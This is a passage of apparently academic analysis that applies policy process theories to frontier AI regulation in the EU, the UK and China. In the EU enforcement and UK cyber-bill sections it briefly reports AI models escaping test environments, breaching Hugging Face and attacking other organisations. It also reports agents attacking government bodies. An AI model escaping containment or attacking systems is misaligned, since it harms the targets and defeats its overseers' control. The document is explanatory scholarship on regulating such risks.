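- **Risks:** The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks. The third draft made only four risks compulsory for every provider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Some members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this made optional what they had meant to be mandatory. The final version kept the four but also requires companies to consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.
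- **Copyright:** The third draft asked developers to find out whether datasets they obtained from others respected copyright. The final version dropped this.
- **Length:** The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final version has 10.

Delegation theory would explain this by the preferences of the agents, here the expert chairs, but the chairs were not free to write what they wanted, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign. The companies therefore had something close to a veto, although Article 56 does not give them one. Meta refused to sign, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, declared the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

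The law sets the duties, but companies helped work out how to meet them, which gave France, Germany and Italy part of the self-regulation they had asked for in 2023. Providers that do not sign the code of practice must still comply and show the Commission by other means that they do.

Even the Code needs interpretation. Its eighth commitment requires developers to decide who in the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how companies should understand that commitment and offers a detailed checklist for dividing up four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Act does not mention any of the four in this context. The checklist is not binding, but a company that ignores it would be taking a risk.

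### Reopening the law

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act entered into force. The immediate reason was that the rules on high-risk uses would apply from August 2026, but much of what companies needed to comply did not yet exist. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Several member states still had not appointed the necessary authorities when the amending law came out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The standards bodies' missed deadlines helped to delay the law, although these bodies had no power to block it.

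The proposal would have let the Commission decide when the high-risk rules applied. Once it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, companies would have had another six or twelve months, depending on the type of system. Parliament and the Council both rejected this mechanism and wrote fixed dates into the law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In terms of the example, they preferred a fixed rule to a better-informed agent. They may have distrusted the Commission's judgement, but they may also have wanted companies to know the dates in advance, a benefit of fixed rules that the example leaves out.

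The details took longer to settle. Officials from 21 member states commented in writing on a compromise text in February 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects their comments. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. In April, negotiators failed to reach a deal at what they expected to be the last trilogue.

The negotiators agreed on delaying the high-risk rules and on banning "nudification" apps, which produce fake sexual images of real people. They disagreed about AI inside machinery, medical devices and other products that the EU already regulates. The centre-right in Parliament wanted these products to follow only the rules for their own sector, and Germany supported it in the Council. The centre-left and several other governments opposed this. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises POLITICO and Euractiv reports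 on these talks.

The German government was divided. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. He leads the Christian Democrats, who belong to the main centre-right group in the European Parliament. The day before the trilogue, members of the German parliament from his coalition partner, the Social Democrats, sent their colleagues in the European Parliament a letter marked "VERY URGENT", urging them to oppose any weakening of the Act's common rules for all sectors.

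A party in the German government opposed the chancellor's position in another institution. Merz could put Germany's weight behind his view in the Council, but he had no authority over Social Democrats in Parliament. A British prime minister seldom faces this problem, because a minister who publicly opposes the government's position usually has to resign. A simple count of veto players in the Council would also miss this division, because it would treat Germany as a single player with one preference.

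Both sides were under time pressure because, without a deal, the high-risk rules would have started to apply in August. This strengthened the position of those who liked the Act as it was, but many of them also wanted a delay, since nobody could enforce the rules properly without standards and authorities.

Parliament and the Council eventually compromised. Parliament replaced its March amendments with the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council accepted it on 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date.

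The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves machinery to its own sector's rules, which gave Germany and the centre-right much of what they wanted. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to those rules through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, but by August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts identifying where a sector's own law already protects people equally well, so that companies can skip the corresponding AI Act requirements.

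Lawmakers thus gave the Commission a question on which they had failed to agree. The negotiators had plenty of information about medical devices, but each side could hope that the Commission would decide in its favour. The example in the theory of delegation explains this badly, because it assumes a single legislature that knows what it wants and lacks only information. Either Parliament or the Council can still object to the Commission's decision, but only with the large majorities that Article 97 requires.

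The early amendment of the Act fits veto player theory fairly well, because positions had changed and the law had worked out differently than expected. The 2024 elections had moved Parliament to the right, and a new German government had taken office in 2025. One reason stated in the amending law is a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Parties mattered more than the theory usually assumes for the EU, since the decisive split divided both Parliament and a national government internally.

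### What changed for general-purpose AI

The amending law hardly touched the duties of general-purpose model developers. It changed who supervises them and how.

The most direct change concerns the Code. Under the 2024 text of Article 56, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, which would have increased the pressure on companies that had refused to sign. Parliament and the Council removed this power, arguing that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission now publishes its own assessment of whether a code is adequate, after taking the AI Board's opinion into account. Under Article 56, it can still set common rules by implementing act if a code is inadequate.

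The new Article 75 extends the AI Office's authority from models to many of the products built on them. If one company or corporate group develops both a model and a system based on it, such as a chatbot, the office alone supervises the system. The same applies to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep control of some areas, such as AI used by banks, the police and courts, and AI inside regulated products.

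For these systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies.

The amending law also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, although a separate procedure determines its budget. Lawmakers limited the Commission's discretion over dates and codes but increased its power over companies. This fits delegation theory if they trusted the Commission more to investigate individual companies than to decide when the law should apply.

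### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission adopted an implementing act on 20 July 2026 that set the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, less than two weeks before its power to enforce them began. The act had been at the top of the Commission's list in February, and the committee of member-state officials had approved the draft.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what "access" to a model can mean. The European Commission can demand the source code and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can require the company to switch off logging so that developers cannot watch how officials test the model. A company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it.

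The regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law. Article 93 of the Act already allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it does not mention interim orders. This important emergency power therefore appears in a text that Parliament never voted on.

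The first serious test followed two incidents that companies disclosed in the summer. OpenAI reported in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

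It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that when the inquiry became public, lawyers questioned whether the law reaches that far. One counterargument is that the incidents show a failure to assess risks properly, which could breach a company's duties for its models on the market. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain had argued in the spring, in an article that the Future of Life Institute summarised, that the Act covers systemic risks throughout a model's life, including training.

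The answer could determine whether EU rules apply to the most capable models, which companies may use internally for months before release. The 2023 negotiators did not settle this clearly. The Commission will have to take a position if it opens proceedings, and the Court of Justice will make the final decision if a company challenges a fine.

### When did the EU decide?

Defenders of theories that focus on how laws are adopted can point out that the most important choices were made in December 2023, when negotiators agreed to regulate general-purpose models, created the two tiers and gave the Commission the power to fine. No committee, expert group or official could have introduced those rules later, and the 2026 amendment left them in place. Later choices also depended on the Act, which determined who would write the details and who could object.

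Many of the choices that cost companies money, or determine how safe a model has to be, were made after the law was adopted. These include the four compulsory risks, the removal of the check on other people's datasets and the rules on access to model weights. A researcher who compared only the laws as adopted would miss all of these choices.

Veto player theory can account for this. George Tsebelis argued that officials have more freedom when there are more veto players, because the officials are then harder to overrule. In the earlier example of a rule on AI models, the Council wanted a strictness of 3 and Parliament wanted 8. Suppose they adopt 5 and the Commission then interprets the law as a 6. The Council would like to overturn this, but Parliament would block any amendment that weakened the rule. If the Commission had interpreted the law as a 4, Parliament would object, but the Council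 would block any amendment that strengthened it. The legislature would therefore not overturn any interpretation between 3 and 8, though the courts still could. The theory predicts that the Commission's own preferences will matter more after adoption than before it.

The multiple streams framework has more difficulty explaining the Code. Its second coupling ends when a political entrepreneur has collected enough votes, but the work on the Code involved no comparable vote and no minister who needed a majority. The final months were closer to a negotiation over signatures. The framework could treat the Code as a separate decision with its own deadline and policy window, but then every implementing measure would need a separate explanation.

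The advocacy coalition framework best fits a process that continues after a law passes, because Sabatier designed it for contests that last a decade or more. Campaigners and companies that disagreed about the Act in 2023 disagreed again about the Code in 2025, in front of different officials. A researcher using the framework would expect the same groups to return for the delegated acts due in 2027.

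Under punctuated equilibrium theory, the Act would count as one large change followed by small adjustments, which is roughly accurate so far. That description would miss an adjustment that is small on paper but changes a great deal in practice, such as a new threshold or a ruling on unreleased models.

Delegation also makes the EU's executive more dominant. The Commission shares power with Parliament and the Council when the EU makes a law, but it drafts most of the instruments that complete the law, assesses the Code and enforces the result. British ministers who fill in the details of laws normally have a majority of their own party behind them. The Commission has no such majority but usually does not need one, because its guidelines require no vote and its delegated acts take effect unless a large majority opposes them.

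## Why has a disciplined UK majority passed no law on frontier AI?

Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. It had promised in its manifesto "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It had no coalition partner to persuade, and the unelected House of Lords can only delay most government bills. Yet by early December 2026 ministers had not introduced an AI bill. The EU, where far more people had to agree, had been enforcing its rules on such models since August.

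Policy process theories mostly explain why proposals succeed or fail. British ministers never put a frontier AI bill to a vote, so the explanation has to come from the stage before a bill reaches Parliament.

### Nearly four years of promises

| Date | Government | Position on binding rules for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Conservative | None; existing regulators apply general principles |
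| February 2024 | Conservative | Probably needed eventually, once the risks are better understood |
| July 2024 | Labour | The government will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" |
| June 2025 | Labour | Postponed, with plans for a broader bill |
| May 2026 | Labour | No AI bill in the programme for the new session |
| October 2026 | Labour, under a new prime minister | A clause on AI security incidents, added to a bill on cyber security |
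| December 2026 | Labour | The business secretary rejects a legal duty to test models before release |

In its 2023 AI white paper, the Conservative government asked regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, but gave them no new powers. Ministers expected to legislate to make regulators consider the principles "when parliamentary time allows". Ministers control most of that time, so the phrase committed them to very little.

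The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then turned to the most capable models. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June Sunak announced an international summit, which he held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models, and Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute to do the testing. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

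This sense of emergency did not lead to a law. A week before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He also didn't need a law to hire researchers or invite foreign leaders, and the institute needed no legal powers as long as the companies cooperated. Executive dominance can therefore make a law less likely, because ministers have quicker ways to respond to a crisis.

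Labour planned to make the voluntary arrangement compulsory. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill to do this would come within a year. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that he had dropped the short bill for a broader one, which would also cover copyright and would not be ready before the next session of Parliament. That session began on 13 May 2026 without an AI bill.

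In the summer of 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister, without a general election. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the white paper and would have been responsible for the bill, ceased to exist, and much of its work went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) presented this as evidence that Britain takes AI seriously.

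Narayan did not want a general AI law either. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued at the Labour conference that autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). He reasoned that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there.

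The legal half of this argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the case. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission mostly risk a civil lawsuit from the owners. Copyright law also does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

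### How the decision moves into the cabinet

A minister who wants a bill first needs other ministers to agree. The department writes to them, and any of them can object. The bill also needs a place in the legislative programme, and departments ask for many more bills than Parliament has time to debate. A cabinet committee chooses among them, and the government's specialist lawyers normally start drafting a bill only after the committee has approved it.

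Ministers set out their legislative programme in the King's Speech, which they write and the monarch reads out at the start of each session. The July 2024 speech mentioned legislation on AI, but the subject did not have enough support to get a bill on the list of about 40 that ministers published with it.

The rules of the House of Commons then protect the programme. Government business takes priority at every sitting, with a few exceptions. In each session the opposition parties choose the subject on 20 days and backbenchers on 35, but those debates do not normally change the law. Backbenchers' own bills get 13 Fridays, and a few opponents can often use up the time by talking.

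Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed a bill that would have created an AI authority to coordinate the existing regulators. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Sunak called the election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, but the Labour government did not give it time in the Commons.

Whips, the MPs who organise their party's votes, ensure that government bills pass. They tell members each week which votes matter most, and a member who defies them on an important vote can lose the party's support. Ministers and their parliamentary aides must vote with the government or resign. The law allows up to 95 ministers in the Commons, so together with their aides they make up around a third of Labour's MPs.

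Even so, MPs can defeat their own government when enough of them object. In the summer of 2025, more than 120 Labour MPs signed an amendment to stop a bill that cut disability benefits. On 1 July, during the debate, ministers gave up the main cut, and the bill then passed its first important vote by 335 to 260. This case contradicts the prediction that a secure majority passes ministers' bills with little change. But while rebels can stop an existing bill, they have no comparable way to make ministers introduce one.

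### A majority that removed an AI rule

Peers did pass a binding rule for AI developers in 2025, and the government used its majority in the Commons to remove it.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill mainly dealt with matters such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data. While it was before Parliament, ministers were consulting on a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent, proposed requiring developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used. The Lords first backed her by 145 votes to 126 in January 2025, and the Commons removed the provisions.

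In May she tried again, and the bill began to move back and forth between the two Houses. Peers voted for versions of her amendment four times in less than four weeks:

| Date | Lords votes for | Lords votes against |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May 2025 | 289 | 118 |
| 2 June 2025 | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June 2025 | 221 | 116 |

The Commons rejected each version, by 297 votes to 168 on 14 May and by 195 to 124 on 22 May. The first time, the government relied on the Commons' traditional control over public spending, since enforcing the rule would have cost money. The Lords gave way in June, as an unelected chamber usually does, and the bill became law on 19 June. Ministers' only concession was a promise to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

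Party discipline worked here much as the theories predict. The government won although it lost every vote in the Lords. But the fight over an amendment to a bill about something else lasted for months, and musicians and authors criticised ministers heavily in public. An AI bill would have given the same peers a far better place to attach the amendment. Within days of the fourth vote, the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the AI bill. The timing suggests that the Lords affected the decision by making any AI bill more troublesome, though ministers may also have had practical reasons to settle copyright and safety together.

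### An AI clause in a cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is an example of how an AI rule can be included in a bill already in the legislative programme. The bill updates Britain's only cross-sector cyber security regulations. It covers organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and data centres, and lets regulators extend duties to their critical suppliers.

UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that ministers introduced the bill on 12 November 2025 and that a committee of MPs finished examining it on 24 February 2026. The bill then made no progress in the Commons chamber for 16 weeks. When the session ended, ministers carried it over and reintroduced it on 14 May, the day after the King's Speech that left out AI. The Commons completed the bill's remaining stages in a single day, 16 June.

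In that day's debate, the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel proposed what campaigners call a kill switch. His amendment would have allowed regulations to give the secretary of state "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. The minister could then have ordered data centres, or the AI systems running in them, to be shut down. The bill left the Commons without this clause.

Opposition proposals also failed. MPs voted 255 to 77 against one that would have required a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology in important networks, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government won by 178 votes with far fewer than its 400 or so MPs.

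The pressure grew over the summer, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. Ministers still refused to bring AI developers into the bill when a Lords committee debated it on 1 and 3 September. A few days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

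The refusal was less firm than it looked. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported on 4 September that ministers were already exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. British ministers often resist an amendment in committee because they dislike its wording or have not agreed a position, then return with their own version at the next stage.

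In the following weeks, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI companies were not acting responsibly, and there were reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Breese connects both with the growing calls for a law. On 12 October ministers announced that they would consider stronger protections in the bill, including against AI systems that evade human control. They would work through the details with parliamentarians and technical experts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They tabled their clause seven days later.

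Telecompaper reported that the government's aim for the clause was to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith, who opposes the clause, instead describes a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to carry out tests themselves and penalise those that refuse. In her example, if an energy company builds on an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as critical suppliers.

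Both descriptions could prove right, because ministers will settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Parliament can accept or reject such regulations but can almost never amend them, and the Commons last rejected one in 1979. Delegation theory predicts that lawmakers will limit an official whose aims differ from theirs. Here the ministers who will receive the power also lead the majority that grants it, so they have little reason to write strict limits.

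### How much scrutiny the clause received

Most of the committees examining the bill had finished their work before the clause appeared. The committee of MPs had collected written evidence in February from Microsoft, National Grid, the campaign group PauseAI UK and others. The Lords committee on the constitution reported on 1 July, and the Lords committee on ministers' delegated powers reported on 21 July, three months before the clause appeared.

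Smith overstates the problem in complaining that ministers left perhaps one day to examine the clause, because the Commons has to agree to whatever the Lords adds. But Commons debates on Lords amendments usually last only a few hours, and no committee takes evidence first. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that a major vote on the bill was due on 24 November. The bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, so it was not yet law in early December, and Britain had no AI-specific powers over developers.

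General-purpose models also entered the EU's AI Act as a late addition to a bill about something else. That addition led to two years of drafts and a public dispute between governments. In Britain, one party controlled the drafting of the clause, the timetable and the Commons majority, so ministers were able to table the clause a week after announcing the idea.

### What backbenchers can achieve

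Select committees are the main way for backbenchers to press for laws that ministers have not proposed. They take evidence, question ministers and publish recommendations, often with cross-party support. The government normally replies within two months but does not have to agree.

In August 2023 the Commons science committee, which had a Conservative chair and majority, called for a narrowly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech. It argued that Britain might otherwise fall behind the EU and the United States. The King's Speech that November contained no such bill.

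The Labour government also faced calls for legislation. Campaigners, peers and some Labour MPs were already making them when a Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The head of the intelligence service MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also called for testing before release to become normal practice. The government's formal reply to the committee was not due until January, but on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, gives his main reason as the risk of Britain losing access to the most advanced models.

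Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, objected that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, and Reynolds's claim that no country could pass such rules alone is hard to reconcile with California's binding rules for the largest developers. However, many of those developers are based in California, so they would find it much harder to withdraw from there than from Britain. Reynolds was describing a risk, and ministers may be unwilling to take it even though Parliament could legally pass such a law.

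Backbenchers have had more success when a bill was already going through Parliament. Sobel's clause failed in June, but by October ministers had taken up its general subject and written their own rule. He should not be credited with the result, because the summer's incidents came in between, but his clause and the peers' amendments gave ministers a ready place to legislate when they wanted one.

### Explaining a law that nobody proposed

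A bill that ministers considered and dropped leaves few public traces, unlike an enacted one, which researchers can follow through drafts and votes. Ministers argue in private and defend the outcome together, and the government normally releases cabinet papers only after about 20 years.

Political scientists have faced this problem before. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power also includes the ability to keep an issue from reaching a decision. Critics replied that nobody can observe a decision that did not happen. Matthew Crenson got round this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, whose air was just as dirty, did not until 1962. Crenson could then look for differences between the towns that might explain the delay.

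The Labour government legislated on some AI problems but not on frontier models. Narayan's October speech lists a ban on using AI to create intimate images without consent and a planned ban on social media for under-16s. The same ministers added the AI clause to the cyber bill. The government had the same majority, whips and House of Lords in all these cases, so none of these can explain why it treated frontier models differently. The explanation must lie in what ministers wanted or feared.

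Ministers may have held back a bill because they feared opposition in the House of Lords, and the copyright dispute supports this explanation. But that fear cannot explain why they left the bill out of their legislative programme in July 2024, before the dispute began. They may also have lacked time for a bill in their first session, although that session lasted almost two years.

A second possibility is that the prime minister's priorities changed. In January 2025 Starmer accepted nearly all the recommendations of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which dealt mostly with data centres, computing power and the use of AI in public services. The bill's postponement became public five months later. His response to the plan is useful evidence of his priorities because it came before the outcome and was a separate decision.

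The third possible explanation is Reynolds's fear of losing access to American models. It fits the pattern fairly well, since a company is unlikely to respond to a rule on fake images by denying Britain a tool that its cyber defenders need. The same ministers were willing to confront Elon Musk over such images, so they were not simply afraid of American companies. But Reynolds gave this reason in December 2026, after two years of delay, so it may not be the original one.

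Ministerial turnover probably made this worse. Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and the department ceased to exist the following year. Each new minister had to learn the subject and could drop a predecessor's plan without defending the decision in a vote.

### Where the theories hold

Four events could count as policy windows in the multiple streams framework. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Sunak created an institute. After the change of government in July 2024, Labour made a promise and then let it lapse. Only the change of prime minister in 2026 and the AI incidents of that summer, which came close together, led to a legal text.

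The change of prime minister alone does not seem to have been enough, because Burnham's ministers were still refusing amendments in early September. The incidents look more important. They too had begun before the refusal, but their number and the public attention to them changed afterwards.

The failed window of 2024 is harder for the framework to explain. The solution was ready, since the companies already accepted testing and the bill would only have made it compulsory. Kyle was a sponsor with a cabinet seat. A defender can say that the politics stream was not ready because Starmer preferred growth, and the *Action Plan* is independent evidence of that preference. But this defence makes the opinion of a few people at the top of the government the decisive part of the politics stream, which is closer to the framework's version for autocracies than was probably intended.

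The secure-majority prediction applies to the cyber bill because ministers put it forward, and they kept control of its content, as predicted. But the bill was not law more than a year after its introduction, and the longest gap, in spring 2026, was in a timetable that the government controls. A secure majority makes it easy to pass a bill but does much less to make ministers hurry.

Veto player theory fits everything that happened but does little to explain it. The theory counts the governing party as one player, but the way ministers agree on bills suggests there are more before a bill reaches Parliament. Any department can object and the cabinet seldom votes, so a bill needs something close to general consent. Tsebelis's finding that internal divisions make change easier assumes a group that decides by majority, and such divisions make change harder when a group decides by consent.

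Punctuated equilibrium theory fits the British and EU outcomes fairly well. It predicts frequent small adjustments where decisions are easy to make, and Britain produced a white paper, a taskforce, an institute that it later renamed, and a clause in a bill on another subject. The EU produced one very large law after years of negotiation. Two cases cannot show that institutional friction caused the difference.

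The advocacy coalition framework suggests that an election is the most likely trigger for a major policy change, but the 2024 election replaced every minister without producing one. This may be because the AI policy specialists stayed. Matt Clifford, an investor who helped organise Sunak's summit, wrote the *Action Plan* for Starmer. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak had chosen to lead the taskforce that became the institute, remained its chair under Labour. Conservative and Labour ministers both believed that the state should test powerful models with the companies' cooperation, and they differed mainly over whether to make this compulsory. In the framework's terms, that difference is closer to one of secondary beliefs than of policy core beliefs, so the same coalition may have governed AI policy before and after the election.

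## Can theories built for democracies explain China's rules?

British ministers controlled Parliament but passed no law on frontier AI, while Chinese officials, who face no opposition party, wrote binding rules for chatbots within months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023, 132 days after the release of ChatGPT, and the final version in July. But China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, the cabinet, announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one, and by early December 2026 the government had not published a draft.

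The main policy process theories mostly describe politicians who need votes. The officials who write China's AI rules need other officials to agree instead, and the Communist Party's leaders can overrule them all. The theories are useful in China only if they still work when most of the bargaining takes place between ministries.

### What a department can do alone

The rank of a Chinese rule limits what officials can put in it. A national law can create new duties and heavy penalties, such as the fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover in the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Departmental measures, which rank lowest, can do much less.

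China's Legislation Law bars departments from adding to people's duties without a basis in a law or a State Council decision. In 2021 the State Council capped the fines that departments can create on their own authority, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in most fields. It can also annul departmental measures it considers inappropriate.

In return, a department can act quickly. According to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, the public had until 10 May to comment on the chatbot draft, so companies and scholars had about a month.

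### Who writes the rules

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) worked backwards from the finished rules to find where each provision came from. He describes a funnel with four layers: events in the world, the priorities of President Xi Jinping and the Party, debate among scholars, companies and journalists, and finally the bureaucracy. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the general direction. He managed the COVID-19 lockdowns in detail, but Sheehan found no sign that he did the same with the AI rules.

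The last layer is the most orderly. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reconstructed how the CAC drafted its rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated media (2022). One of the agency's bureaus takes the lead and consults outside lawyers and engineers, sometimes more than a hundred for a single rule, and may ask some of them to write passages. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, other ministries and the public. Officials revise it and send it to the ministries again before publishing the final version.

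The CAC needs this help because its main experience is in controlling online content. At early meetings, company representatives had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials.

Public anger can also lead to a provision in a rule. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how two food-delivery companies' algorithms set such short delivery times that couriers ran red lights to meet them, and some died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and spread quickly online. The 2021 rules require companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this requirement. Meanwhile, the police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes.

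Companies can influence how regulators frame an issue. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, a large technology company, published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted both the term and the report's much broader definition, so the rules covered AI-generated text as well as faked videos. The report may have helped bring more of Tencent's own business under regulation.

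Other ministries add provisions when they join. The CAC issued the draft algorithm rules alone in August 2021, and the market regulator signed the final version that December. That version added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. The market regulator enforces competition law, so Sheehan thinks it probably asked for the ban.

### How the chatbot rules became softer

Regulators signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules covered most online generative AI services, but CAC officials had written them with faked videos in mind and decided that chatbots needed separate rules.

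The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI rules met what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls unprecedented pushback from the country's AI policy community. Scholars held round tables and published proposed changes. Baidu, which had opened its Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. In July, seven departments issued a version that adopted many of these suggestions.

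Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces China Law Translate's English version of the final text. The table compares four provisions.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 measures |
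|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that develop or use generative AI to serve the public, with no stated exception for research | Companies that offer it to the public; the text expressly exempts research and in-house use |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Forbidden output | Providers must filter it and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Providers must stop it, correct the model and report to the regulator, with no three-month deadline |
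| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | None of its own; officials can issue warnings, suspend services or apply other laws |

Officials kept the core political requirements. Both versions require content to reflect "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that calls for overthrowing the socialist system.

The parts that regulators softened were mostly new. Nobody knew how to guarantee the truth of billions of web pages, and no earlier rule had set a three-month deadline for retraining. The CAC kept the content rules, security assessments and public register of algorithms that it had already used. It also returned to the 2021 test for registration, which covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

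The details came later, in February 2024, when a technical standards body associated with the CAC issued security requirements that include tests for models. The tester draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of another 300 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. The second test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything remotely political.

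In practice, registration works like a licence, because a company cannot normally offer such a service to the public until regulators have accepted its filing. The CAC counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024.

### Labels, a new article and a missing law

Chinese regulators often issue a rule quickly, see where it falls short, and replace or extend it, as they did with labels for AI-generated content. In 2019 they required conspicuous labels on faked audio and video. The 2022 rules added hidden watermarks, and a technical standard followed in 2023. In March 2025 the CAC and three other departments issued separate labelling measures, which took effect that September. Providers must now add a label that users can see and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files and mark them as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content.

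The Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and supervision. The article places no detailed duties on companies, but it gives government departments a legal basis for further measures. Legislators added the article between the first and second readings, so China, too, first legislated on AI through a late addition to a bill on another subject.

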